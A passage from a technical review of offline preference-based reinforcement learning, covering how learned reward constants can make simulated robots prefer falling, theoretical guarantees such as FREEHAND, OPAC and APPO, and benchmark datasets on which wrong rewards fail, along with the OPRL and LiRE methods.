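Finally, suppose the dataset includes the fall and records it as the end of the episode, so the value after it is 0. With the reversed reward, running one step and then falling is worth −0.5, which is better than standing or running forever. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the falls from their wrong-reward datasets for hopper and walker2d. Most preference experiments use D4RL without mentioning such a deletion, so they lack this protection.

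### Adding a constant to a learned reward

Comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine a reward's overall level, so a learned reward may contain an arbitrary constant $c$ at every step. This matters most when falls remain in the data, because a run that ends after $T$ steps gains

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},$$

which depends on $T$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a run that ends after one step gains $c$, while one that never ends gains $10c$.

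Suppose the robot's learned rewards are the true ones minus 0.6, which gives −0.1 for running and −0.5 for standing. Over 100 steps, running now sums to −10 and standing to −50. The true sums are 50 and 10, so the difference is still 40 and the learned rewards fit the labels exactly as well as the true ones do. But running forever has a discounted return of −1, while running one step and then falling has a return of −0.1 if the fall is recorded as the end of the episode. The best policy under the learned rewards is therefore to fall over, even though they rank every pair of running and standing clips correctly.

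A constant that is too high also does harm. Suppose running carries a 10 per cent risk of falling at each step. With the true rewards, running is worth $0.5/(1-0.9\times0.9)=2.6$ and standing is worth 1. Adding 1 to every step raises running to 7.9 and standing to 11, so the policy stops running.

Labels on clips that contain falls can help, because the model may learn a low reward for the step on which the robot falls. But that penalty has to be larger than the discounted total of the constant negative reward that the robot avoids by falling. At the more usual discount of 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step forever adds up to −10. A model with a tanh output can't give the fall a reward below −1, so falling still yields the higher return.

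Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best only if runs can end. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to a reward, for any function $h$ of the state, does not change which policies are best. If $h$ has the same value everywhere, the added term is the constant $-(1-\gamma)h$, so a constant is harmless in a process that never ends. Li and colleagues build on this to show that if a learned reward differs from some such transformation of the true one by at most $\epsilon_1$ on every recorded step, the policy loses at most about $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. For an error of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 2 points out of a maximum of 100. When a run ends, there is no next state to supply the term $\gamma h(s')$, so a constant can change the ranking of policies unless $h$ is zero at the end.

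Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they found that performance "severely deteriorates" in some locomotion tasks if the reward network has no final activation. They write that the activation scales the reward to between 0 and 1, but their list of settings gives ReLU, which removes negative values and has no upper limit. They used the activation for hopper and walker2d, whose runs can end early, and for all three reward models they trained.

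They suspect that the survival instinct is the cause, and that negative rewards drive the policy to end the run by taking dangerous actions outside the data. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' theorem, because a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm stays within the data even if every reward is negative. The constant is a simpler explanation, provided that the recorded falls stay in the data as terminal states with a value of zero. IQL, which Gao and colleagues used, can then learn to fall using only recorded actions.

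Keeping the reward above zero also favours staying up, whether or not the network learned that from the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the activation may impose a bias that the true reward does not have. Their comparison between reward models is still fair because all three use the same activation, but some of the hopper and walker2d scores may come from the activation. Training IQL on a constant positive reward in the same pipeline would measure how much.

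The level and scale of a reward can affect performance even when all runs have the same length. *TROFI* (2025), which learns a reward from ranked recordings, rescaled the true reward on halfcheetah-medium to look more like its learned one. Performance improved, even though the rescaling should not have changed the best policy. The researchers suggest that the rescaled reward was easier for the value network to fit. A learned reward could therefore beat the true one on a benchmark because of its scale, even if it contains no better information.

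### Limits of the explanation

The theorem requires sufficient pessimism, and how much is sufficient depends on the reward. Li and colleagues varied ATAC's $\beta$ between 0.1 and 100, where lower values are more pessimistic. In their tuning, the lowest value gave the best true return on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets when the reward was reversed, compared with 4 when it was correct. The theory predicts this, because keeping the policy close to the data takes more pessimism when the reward is misleading. A $\beta$ that suits a good reward may therefore be too high for a bad one, although $\beta=100$ was enough on hopper-medium with a reward of zero.

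The benchmarks only loosely meet the formal conditions. The proofs of admissibility assume a finite number of states and actions, while the robots have continuous ones. The proofs also don't account for the difficulty of finding a surviving policy by training a neural network. The data is also supposed to cover the best policy, which is unlikely when it was recorded from a half-trained or random robot. For such data, the theorem can at best explain performance close to the best that the data allows.

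The idea of support is hard to apply to noisy recordings. Most of Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings contain Gaussian noise, which gives every action some probability. Almost no action in the visited states is then formally outside the support, so the constraint excludes very little. In practice, an action's rarity is probably what restrains an algorithm, as in PEVI's penalty. The theorem does not account for rarity, only for whether an action's probability is zero.

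Three of the five algorithms tested have no proof of admissibility, including IQL, the usual choice in preference experiments. Yet on hopper-medium-expert with reversed rewards, the hopper trained with IQL stayed upright for 883 steps on average, compared with 542 for behavior cloning. Li and colleagues say that IQL can sometimes be pessimistic enough without an explicit penalty, but they do not identify when.

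The decision transformer is harder to explain this way, since it estimates no values and has no pessimism to adjust. With a reward of zero on hopper-medium-replay, it kept the robot upright for 742 steps, more than twice as long as the cloned policy did. The target return that it receives as input seems to matter little, so some other property of the method must keep the robot upright. Li and colleagues drew this target from the top tenth of returns in the data. With random positive rewards, those returns belong to the longest recordings, so the target could convey length bias. But with reversed rewards, the top returns should come mostly from recordings that ended quickly, and the robot still stayed upright for 826 steps.

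Algorithms designed without pessimism would be a sharper test. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents one and evaluates it on 12 of the D4RL locomotion datasets. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a method to keep a hopper upright when trained with a reward of zero. If it did, pessimism could not be the whole explanation. Experiments could also test the theory on pessimistic algorithms that use a learned model of the environment. Li and colleagues proved that four of these are admissible but did not run wrong-reward experiments on any of them.

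Some researchers have since treated this explanation as settled when choosing datasets. For example, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the survival instinct as its reason for using Meta-World datasets on which random and constant rewards fail.

### Useful robustness, safety and harmful bias

Li and colleagues regard the survival instinct as mostly good news, even though it is a problem for benchmarks. With suitable data, someone could train a useful policy where a reward is hard to write, and could shape the policy's behaviour by choosing what to record. They also point to cases where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, such as harming patients to teach a medical system to avoid harm. A pessimistic algorithm could learn from acceptable behaviour alone.

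Their safety result follows from the bound on leaving the data. If the recordings contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The recordings can come from an unsafe policy if someone deletes the unsafe states afterwards. But that person has to know which states are unsafe, so the safety information comes from the choice of data instead of the reward.

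To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from an offline version of Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe steps. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without telling either algorithm about costs. They compared the results with the benchmark's own results for the best specialised safety method on each task. On the eight tasks with a simple point robot, ATAC kept its cost within the limit on five and the specialised methods on four. ATAC failed badly on the circle tasks, with costs between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

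These runs combined deletion with the benchmark's own rewards, so they do not show safety under a wrong reward. The evidence for that comes from the locomotion tasks, where ATAC and PSPI, trained with each of the three wrong rewards, usually stayed up longer than cloned policies. In at least one clear failure, PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert lasted only 546 steps on average.

The same mechanism works against a user whose wishes conflict with the data. Suppose someone wants the hopper to lie down safely, but every recording stops before the robot reaches the ground. A pessimistic algorithm will avoid lying down because it is outside the data. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so more or better preference labels would not help. Li and colleagues give social bias as a more serious example. If past decisions in a dataset were unfair to a group, relabelling them with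 a fairer reward may not correct the policy, because the data may contain very few fairer decisions.

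## What theory guarantees when a policy is learned from comparisons

Li and colleagues' theorem concerns learners whose reward is wrong. Other theorems ask how well a learner can do when its only information about the task is a list of comparisons that do reflect the true reward. A typical result is a bound that holds with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le B(n,H,C),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ the best one, $n$ the number of comparisons and $H$ the number of steps in a run. $J$ is now the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over those $H$ steps. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy does:

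$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)} .$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu$ is the policy that made the recordings. If the best policy makes a certain move at step 40 in 20 per cent of its runs and the recordings show it in 2 per cent, the ratio there is 10. If the recordings never show it, $C$ is infinite. The learner can then still be compared with the best policy that the data covers.

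### Pessimism about the reward

Choosing the policy that maximizes a reward fitted to the labels can fail however many labels there are. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a choice between four actions in which the action with the highest fitted reward is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best one, for any number of labels $n$ above 1. This happens because the fitted reward can be far too high for actions that appear in few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues instead judge each policy by its lowest value under any reward that is plausible given the labels. On the same problem, the gap between this method and the best action shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

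For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues mention CQL, IQL and ATAC as heuristic substitutes. These algorithms discourage actions missing from the recordings, but they make no allowance for steps missing from the comparisons. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, IQL treated the predicted rewards as exact even on steps that no comparison covered.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps the set $\mathcal R$ of all rewards that explain the labels nearly as well as the best fit does. With the recordings as the reference, it returns

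$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big).$$

It subtracts the recordings' return because comparisons reveal only differences between returns.

The shortfall of FREEHAND is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt n$, where $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the preference curve. For Bradley-Terry labels and returns between 0 and $R$, $\kappa=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, which is 5.1 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=10$. The number of labels needed grows with $\kappa^2$. When one run is far better than the other, the judge almost always prefers it, so the label contains little information about the size of the gap.

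### Coverage of steps and coverage of whole runs

FREEHAND's guarantee also requires the recordings to cover whole runs of the target policy, at least in the worst case. If the recording policy picks the right action half the time at each of 100 steps, the ratio for any single step can be 2, but the ratio for the whole correct run is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough in general. In their example, only the last two steps matter, and each offers a choice between actions A and B. Half the recordings take A then B, and the other half take B then A, so the per-step coefficient is only 2. The true reward is either 1 for each A or 1 for each B. Every recording earns 1 either way, so the labels are random 50/50 and no number of them can distinguish the two rewards. A policy that earns $x$ under one reward earns $2-x$ under the other,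 so every policy falls at least 1 short of the maximum of 2 under one of them.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove a guarantee that uses the per-step coefficient. They assume that a single policy made all the recordings and chose each action based only on the current state and step. If such a policy used both actions at both steps, it would sometimes record AA and BB, and comparing those would reveal the true reward.

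Their proof relies on an inequality that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie introduced in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). For any bounded function $g$ of state and action,

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\le H\,C\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Let $g$ be the error of the fitted reward at each step. The right-hand side contains the error on the returns of recorded runs, which labels on whole runs can reduce. The left-hand side is the error on the best policy's return. The factor relating the two errors is $HC$, which would be 200 in the 100-step example instead of $10^{30}$.

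Benchmark data often breaks the single-policy assumption. Medium-expert data mixes two sources, and the hard case is such a mixture, with one policy playing AB and the other BA. The violation may be milder for robots, because different policies usually leave the body in different states, so a single policy that conditions on the state could reproduce much of the mixture.

### From scores to comparisons

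Ren and Xie first study a learner that gets one number $Y$ for each run, whose average is the run's total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits a per-step reward $r$ with the squared loss

$$\Big(Y-\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2 .$$

For comparisons, the analysis of OPAC assumes that both runs of each pair are drawn independently from the recording policy and that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model, with a fixed factor multiplying the difference in returns. The usual cross-entropy (logistic) loss on preferences replaces the squared loss, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. In each round, OPAC looks for a reward and a value function that together fit the labels, agree with the recorded transitions and give the current policy a low value relative to the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. Unlike the usual two-stage pipeline, it can revise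 the reward in every round.

Their Theorem 3 says that, with suitable function classes and enough rounds,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac1\alpha}\left[H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{c\,HC}{n}}\right]\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors, while $\alpha$ and $c$ depend on the comparison model over returns from 0 to $H$. Ren and Xie treat that model as fixed. If returns span a wide range, these constants could be very unfavourable, for the same reason $\kappa$ is.

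The numbers below are invented to show how the leading term $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ scales, and they leave out all the hidden factors. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than $H$.

| Steps $H$ | Coverage $C$ | Comparisons $n$ | Leading term | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
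| 100 | 10 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 10,000,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 10,000,000 | 40 | 200 |

Kim and colleagues used at most 1,000 comparisons per dataset. With 1,000 comparisons, 100 steps and $C=10$, the term is ten times the largest possible shortfall, so it excludes no possible shortfall. Halving the term requires four times as many comparisons. If the runs are twice as long, keeping the same shortfall in points requires sixteen times as many.

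The factor $H^2$ is unavoidable in the version with one number per run. Ren and Xie construct a family of problems with one state per step, two actions and $C\le2$, on which every algorithm has a worst-case shortfall of order $H^2/\sqrt n$. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The lower bound for learners that see every step's reward is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so replacing the step rewards with one label raises the lower bound by a factor of $H$. Ren and Xie do not prove a matching lower bound for comparisons.

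The guarantee also depends on the goal being a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie show that if a run succeeds only when every step is right, and the label records only success or failure, some problems need on the order of $2^H$ recordings even with $C\le2$. With 20 steps and one right and one wrong action at each, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million runs. Every failure gets the same label, so the labels do not show which step went wrong.

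Zhan and colleagues' theorem allows rewards that depend on the whole run, which is closer to what Preference Transformer is designed to model. But it requires coverage of whole runs, and its policies can use the full history. The policies that Kim and colleagues trained use only the current state, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### APPO: a game between policy and reward

FREEHAND's search over all plausible rewards is computationally hard in general. Kang and Oh designed APPO to avoid this search (*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). APPO treats learning as a game in which the policy maximises its return and an adversary chooses an unfavourable reward.

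Evaluating a policy under a new reward would normally require running it. APPO avoids this by having the adversary choose a value function $f$, from which a reward follows:

$$r_f(s_h,a_h)=f_h(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb E\big[f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)\big].$$

That is, the reward for a step is its value minus the expected value of what comes next. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Fit a reward $\hat r$ to $M$ labelled pairs with the usual preference loss, and a model of the environment's transitions to $N$ unlabelled pairs.
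2. Start with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.
3. Choose the $f$ that minimises the following sum, with averages taken over the recordings:

$$\sum_h \mathbb E\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big|\big(R_f(\tau^0)-R_f(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat R(\tau^0)-\hat R(\tau^1)\big)\Big| .$$

4. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta f}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
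5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $T$ rounds and return the average of the $T$ policies.

The first term in step 3 estimates how much better the policy does than the recordings under $r_f$, and the adversary makes this as small as it can. The second term keeps $r_f$ close to what the labels support. It takes pairs of recorded runs, $\tau^0$ and $\tau^1$, and compares the difference in their returns $R_f$ under $r_f$ with the difference in their returns $\hat R$ under $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ puts two runs 5 points apart and $r_f$ puts them 3 points apart, the pair adds $2\lambda$ to the average. The design resembles ATAC, but APPO ties the value function to differences between learned returns instead of to recorded rewards.

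The guarantee requires $\lambda$ to exceed the whole-run coverage coefficient. The number of labelled pairs needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for FREEHAND. Unlike FREEHAND, the algorithm can be run in practice, but the number of unlabelled pairs it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many.

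Kang and Oh cite Zhan and colleagues' lower bound as showing that whole-run coverage is essential. Ren and Xie's later result suggests that it may not be essential in APPO's setting, where each step has its own reward and a single policy collects the data.

The version of APPO that Kang and Oh tested uses neural networks and short clips, and replaces the transition model with the next recorded state. Its settings correspond to a $\lambda$ of about 33. Nobody knows the whole-run coefficient for those datasets, so it is unclear whether this value meets the theorem's condition.

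These guarantees assume that nobody has tampered with the labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. They then fit the reward only to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ that it explains best. In their linear setting, the remaining shortfall scales between roughly $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, depending on coverage.

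### Why success with wrong rewards does not contradict the bounds

The guarantees hold for every true reward in a class, so if a judge relabelled the same recordings for a different task, the learned policy would have to change to fit the new task. A benchmark dataset has one true reward, and a policy can perform well under that reward without using the labels.

In Zhan and colleagues' example, a learner that ignores the labels and always plays A scores 2 out of 2 if the benchmark's designer chose to reward A, and 0 if the designer chose B. A results table would show only one of these scores. The lower bound means that every learner fails under at least one of the two rewards, but that may not be the reward the benchmark uses.

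The upper bounds are also consistent with the experiments, because they give a sufficient number of comparisons and a particular dataset may need far fewer. Li and colleagues' theorem describes datasets that need none.

FREEHAND's guarantee also implies that the policy it selects has a true return at least as high as that of the recordings, provided that the true reward is in $\mathcal R$. A policy that copies the recorded behaviour exactly makes $J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$ zero for every reward, and the selected policy must do at least as well in the worst case. This holds even with no labels, when $\mathcal R$ contains every candidate reward. On expert recordings, the method would therefore reach an expert's score without learning anything about the task from comparisons.

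Expert data has a similar effect in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025), although the method collects comparisons online. It first clones a policy from expert demonstrations, then searches only among policies close to that one. For a fixed number of comparisons, the paper's bound on the total shortfall during learning goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

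### Assumptions that robot data strains

Bradley-Terry labels contain more mistakes when two clips have similar true rewards, but a scripted teacher makes none. In APPO's experiments, the teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward if the gap exceeds 12.5, and otherwise declares a tie. Such labels rank clips reliably but do not show how far the gap exceeds the threshold. Human labels differ from the Bradley-Terry model in other ways, because people disagree and may weigh some moments more than others.

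The theorems also assume that the pairs are independent random draws. Methods that choose which pairs to compare, such as those of Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, may make better use of a judge's time, but the bounds as stated do not cover them.

The theory compares whole runs of fixed length, so Ren and Xie can say that adding the same amount to every return is harmless. Most robot experiments instead compare equal-length clips from the middle of runs, and these comparisons do not determine whether staying up is worth anything for a hopper. Comparisons of whole runs would help determine this if a fall were represented as zero reward for the rest of the run.

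Coverage is harder to satisfy with continuous actions. A deterministic policy picks one exact action in each state, and a noisy recording policy picks that same action with probability zero, so $C$ is infinite. Ren and Xie point out that a weaker condition can replace the density ratio, one that compares the two policies only through the functions the learner uses. That condition is hard to check when the learner uses a neural network. OPAC and APPO also start from a uniform choice over a finite set of actions, but a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many actions.

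Finally, the true reward must belong to the class that the learner searches, a condition called realisability. OPAC also needs its value functions to remain in their class after an update under any candidate reward. A benchmark's true reward may come close to realisability because it is a formula over states and actions. A goal that depends on history, such as the double backflip, does not meet the condition unless the state includes the number of rotations so far. When realisability fails, more labels lead the learner towards the best-fitting reward in the wrong class, and the bounds do not guarantee the quality of the resulting policy.

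## Datasets on which wrong rewards fail

A learner that ignores the preference labels can do well only if the recordings already favour the benchmark's task. Two groups looked for data on which such a learner fails. Shin and colleagues kept five D4RL datasets and added tasks that no recording demonstrates. Choi and colleagues made new recordings and trained with wrong rewards to check that the scores fell sharply.

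### The D4RL datasets that Shin and colleagues kept

Shin and colleagues kept the datasets whose degradation percentage reached their threshold: two Maze2D mazes, halfcheetah-random, kitchen-complete and flow-merge-random. In flow-merge-random, the learner directs cars to keep traffic moving where a road joins a highway.

These five datasets are not equally good tests. In the mazes and the traffic task, AWR needs a reward to do anything useful. In the traffic task it earned 85.6 with zero reward, less than the 117.0 of a random policy, and 160.3 with the true reward. On halfcheetah-random, even the true reward gave a return of only 11.0. The robot barely moved, whereas a cheetah that runs well earns more than 11,000. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, zero reward scores 80. The best preference result that Shin and colleagues report for disagreement-based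 queries on this dataset is 113.7 on that scale, a return of about 52.

The same recordings would have been a far better test with CQL, which scored 3,140.7 with the true reward and −158.5 with zero reward. Shin and colleagues used AWR scores to choose their datasets, so the list suits AWR.

### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

The method that Shin and colleagues tested on these datasets is OPRL, short for offline preference-based reward learning. It works as follows.

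1. Collect labels for a few random pairs and train seven reward models on them, each from different starting weights.
2. Draw many candidate pairs from the recordings and let each model vote on which segment has the higher total reward.
3. Ask the judge about the pair with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that vote for one of the segments.
4. Add the answer to the training set, train a little longer, and return to step 2 until the labels run out.
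5. Label every recorded step with the learned reward and run an offline algorithm.

With seven models, the largest possible disagreement is $\tfrac37\times\tfrac47=0.245$, from a four-to-three split. The vote ignores how confident each model is. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried information gain, which uses the probability $p_i$ that model $i$ gives to the first segment being preferred:

$$I=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

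If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If they give 0.55 and 0.45, the gain is only 0.005, because neither model makes a confident prediction for the label to correct. The vote is split evenly in both cases, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for both pairs.

In the mazes, Shin and colleagues started with labels for five random pairs, then labelled one chosen pair per round for ten rounds. With these 15 labels, AWR reached 86.4 per cent of the true reward's performance in the medium maze, compared with 71.6 per cent when the pairs were chosen at random. In the smaller maze, it came close to the true reward's performance within 15 labels. The earlier runs with zero and average rewards had shown that nearly all of this performance depends on the labels.

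The evidence that disagreement is the best way to choose pairs is weaker. Each score is a mean of three runs. An appendix repeats the comparison with an average that gives the best and worst runs less weight, and disagreement's lead over random pairs in the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than one (91.4 against 90.6). One bad run with random pairs probably produced most of the original lead. With CQL in place of AWR, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random in both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 in one and 33.1 against 41.1 in the other.

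More accurate reward models did not always produce better policies either. After ten rounds in the medium maze, the models trained with information gain predicted 82 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, against 78 per cent for those trained with disagreement. But the information-gain policies scored 71.0, against 86.4 for the disagreement policies.

### Tasks that the recordings do not demonstrate

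Shin and colleagues also used existing datasets for new tasks. In one dataset, a ball travels between random points in an open maze. They used preferences to teach the ball to circle the maze counter-clockwise or clockwise, to trace a "2" or a "Z", and to stay near the top. No recording contains a complete orbit, so the learner has to combine segments of different recordings. In another task, the ball has to reach a goal in the medium maze without entering a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 chosen comparisons, the policy took the longer route around the region.

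For these maze tasks, Shin and colleagues show pictures of the paths but no scores. They do give numbers for a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. They changed the simulator so that the pole could swing below the track without ending the run, then recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, each 200 steps long. They used these recordings to train one policy to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions.

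| Average steps out of 200 | Random recordings | OPRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced and cart in view | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Pole turning clockwise and cart in view | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Pole turning counter-clockwise and cart in view | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The two spinning tasks show whether a learner uses the labels, without a separate control. A learner that ignores the labels trains the same policy for both tasks. The pole can turn in only one direction at a time, so that policy's two counts add up to at most 200. OPRL's counts add up to 318.6. The two tasks are a practical version of Zhan and colleagues' example with two opposite rewards.

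The measurements are limited as a benchmark because the spinning counts record only the direction of the pole, although the stated preference was for spinning as fast as possible. Shin and colleagues also did not run other reward-learning methods on these tasks, so the results show that OPRL used its labels but not whether it used them better than another method would.

### New recordings, checked with wrong rewards

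Choi and colleagues wanted to compare methods with 500 or 1,000 preference labels on tasks that clearly need a reward. They made most of their data in Meta-World and some in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated tasks such as walking and hopping.

For each task's medium-replay data, they trained soft actor-critic online with the true reward from three random starting points, and stored everything the agent did until it succeeded about half the time. Because they measured success only every 50,000 steps, the agents stopped at different success rates, from 32 per cent on the sweep task to 78 per cent on lever-pull. The early data from each run comes from an agent that could not yet do the task.

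Choi and colleagues' medium-expert data for Meta-World mixes 600 runs per task. One hundred come from the scripted expert for the task, half of them with different object and goal positions. Another 100 come from experts at other tasks, 200 from a random policy, and 200 from a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise. They added Gaussian noise to the actions of every policy. This data contains much less competent behaviour than the D4RL data of the same name, half of which comes from an expert.

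A scripted teacher labelled pairs of 25-step segments. The true reward is between 0 and 10 per step, so a segment's total is between 0 and 250. The teacher preferred the segment with the larger total, or declared a tie if the totals differed by less than 12.5.

Before comparing methods, Choi and colleagues trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues had used. The table gives success rates in per cent.

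| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown, replay | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| box-close, replay | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dial-turn, replay | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| sweep, replay | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| button-press-topdown-wall, replay | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| sweep-into, replay | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| drawer-open, replay | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
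| lever-pull, replay | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| box-close, medium-expert | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| sweep, medium-expert | 85.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| hammer, medium-expert | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

On the eight replay datasets, IQL succeeds 86 per cent of the time on average with the true reward and 10 per cent with a zero reward. Results on the three DMControl datasets are similar. On walker-walk, for example, the return is 839.6 with the true reward, 189.6 with a zero reward and 28.8 with the reversed reward.

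Some of the wrong-reward scores are well above zero. On drawer-open, for example, a policy with no reward information opens the drawer a quarter of the time, so a preference method must beat that figure to show that it learned from the labels.

Choi and colleagues ran these checks only with IQL. IQL had also failed with a zero reward on D4RL's medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d, where the more pessimistic ATAC did far better. ATAC might gain less on the new Meta-World data, because all runs have equal length and so early endings can't separate good runs from bad. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, where runs also have equal length, ATAC with a zero reward did no better than behaviour cloning. But nobody has published ATAC runs on the Meta-World data, so the checks support these datasets only as tests for methods that use IQL.

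### Ranked lists instead of separate pairs

Choi and colleagues proposed listwise reward estimation (LiRE) alongside the data. The judge compares two segments at a time, as usual, but LiRE reuses segments across comparisons to build a ranking.

LiRE places each new segment in a ranked list by binary insertion sort. Suppose the list already has seven groups of tied segments, ordered from worst (group 1) to best (group 7). LiRE draws a new segment and asks the judge to compare it with a member of group 4. If the new segment is better, LiRE next asks for a comparison with group 6, and if it is worse than group 6, with group 5. If the judge declares a tie with group 5, the segment joins that group. If it beats group 5, it becomes a new group between 5 and 6. Three answers are enough to place the segment relative to everything in the list.

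LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers, because longer lists need more comparisons per segment, so the judge sees fewer different segments. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, 100 answers were enough to rank about 47 segments into nine groups, which gave about 1,130 labelled pairs. With 500 answers, LiRE therefore trains on more than 5,600 pairs from about 240 segments, while random sampling gives 500 pairs from 1,000 segments.

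The extra pairs help to order the rewards. If segment $c$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $a$, the reward model has to place all three on one scale. With separate pairs, most segments appear in only one comparison, so the model learns little about how they compare with the rest.

LiRE assumes that the judge's answers, including ties, are transitive, but even the scripted teacher's answers are not. Totals of 100 and 110 tie, as do 110 and 120, but 120 beats 100. If all three segments end up in one group, LiRE records a tie between 100 and 120 that the teacher would not have given. A wrong answer can also do more damage in LiRE than in a separate pair, because an error early in the search puts the segment in the wrong part of the list and mislabels many pairs. But when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the answers, LiRE's performance fell less than that of a plain network trained on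 separate pairs. On lever-pull, LiRE did better with 30 per cent of answers flipped than the plain network did with none.

### A linear score function

LiRE also changes the formula that links rewards to preferences. The usual formula takes the exponential of each segment's total reward, while LiRE uses the total itself:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1)+R(\sigma^0)},\qquad R(\sigma)=\sum_t\big(1+\tanh f(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

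Here $f$ is the output of the network, and adding 1 to the tanh keeps every total positive.

The linear formula spreads out the rewards of the best segments. If each of three segments beats the one below it with probability 0.731, their totals could be 1, 2 and 3 under the exponential formula. Under the linear one, each total has to be 2.72 times the one below it, so they could be 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The gap between the best two is then almost three times the gap between the worst two. Choi and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy learner separate excellent behaviour from good.

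It also changes what the labels can determine. Adding a constant to the reward now changes the predictions, since totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.6 while 103 and 102 give 0.502. Multiplying both totals by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. The difference has little effect on the policy learner in these experiments, because Choi and colleagues rescale all learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 before training the policy.

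### The comparison at 500 labels

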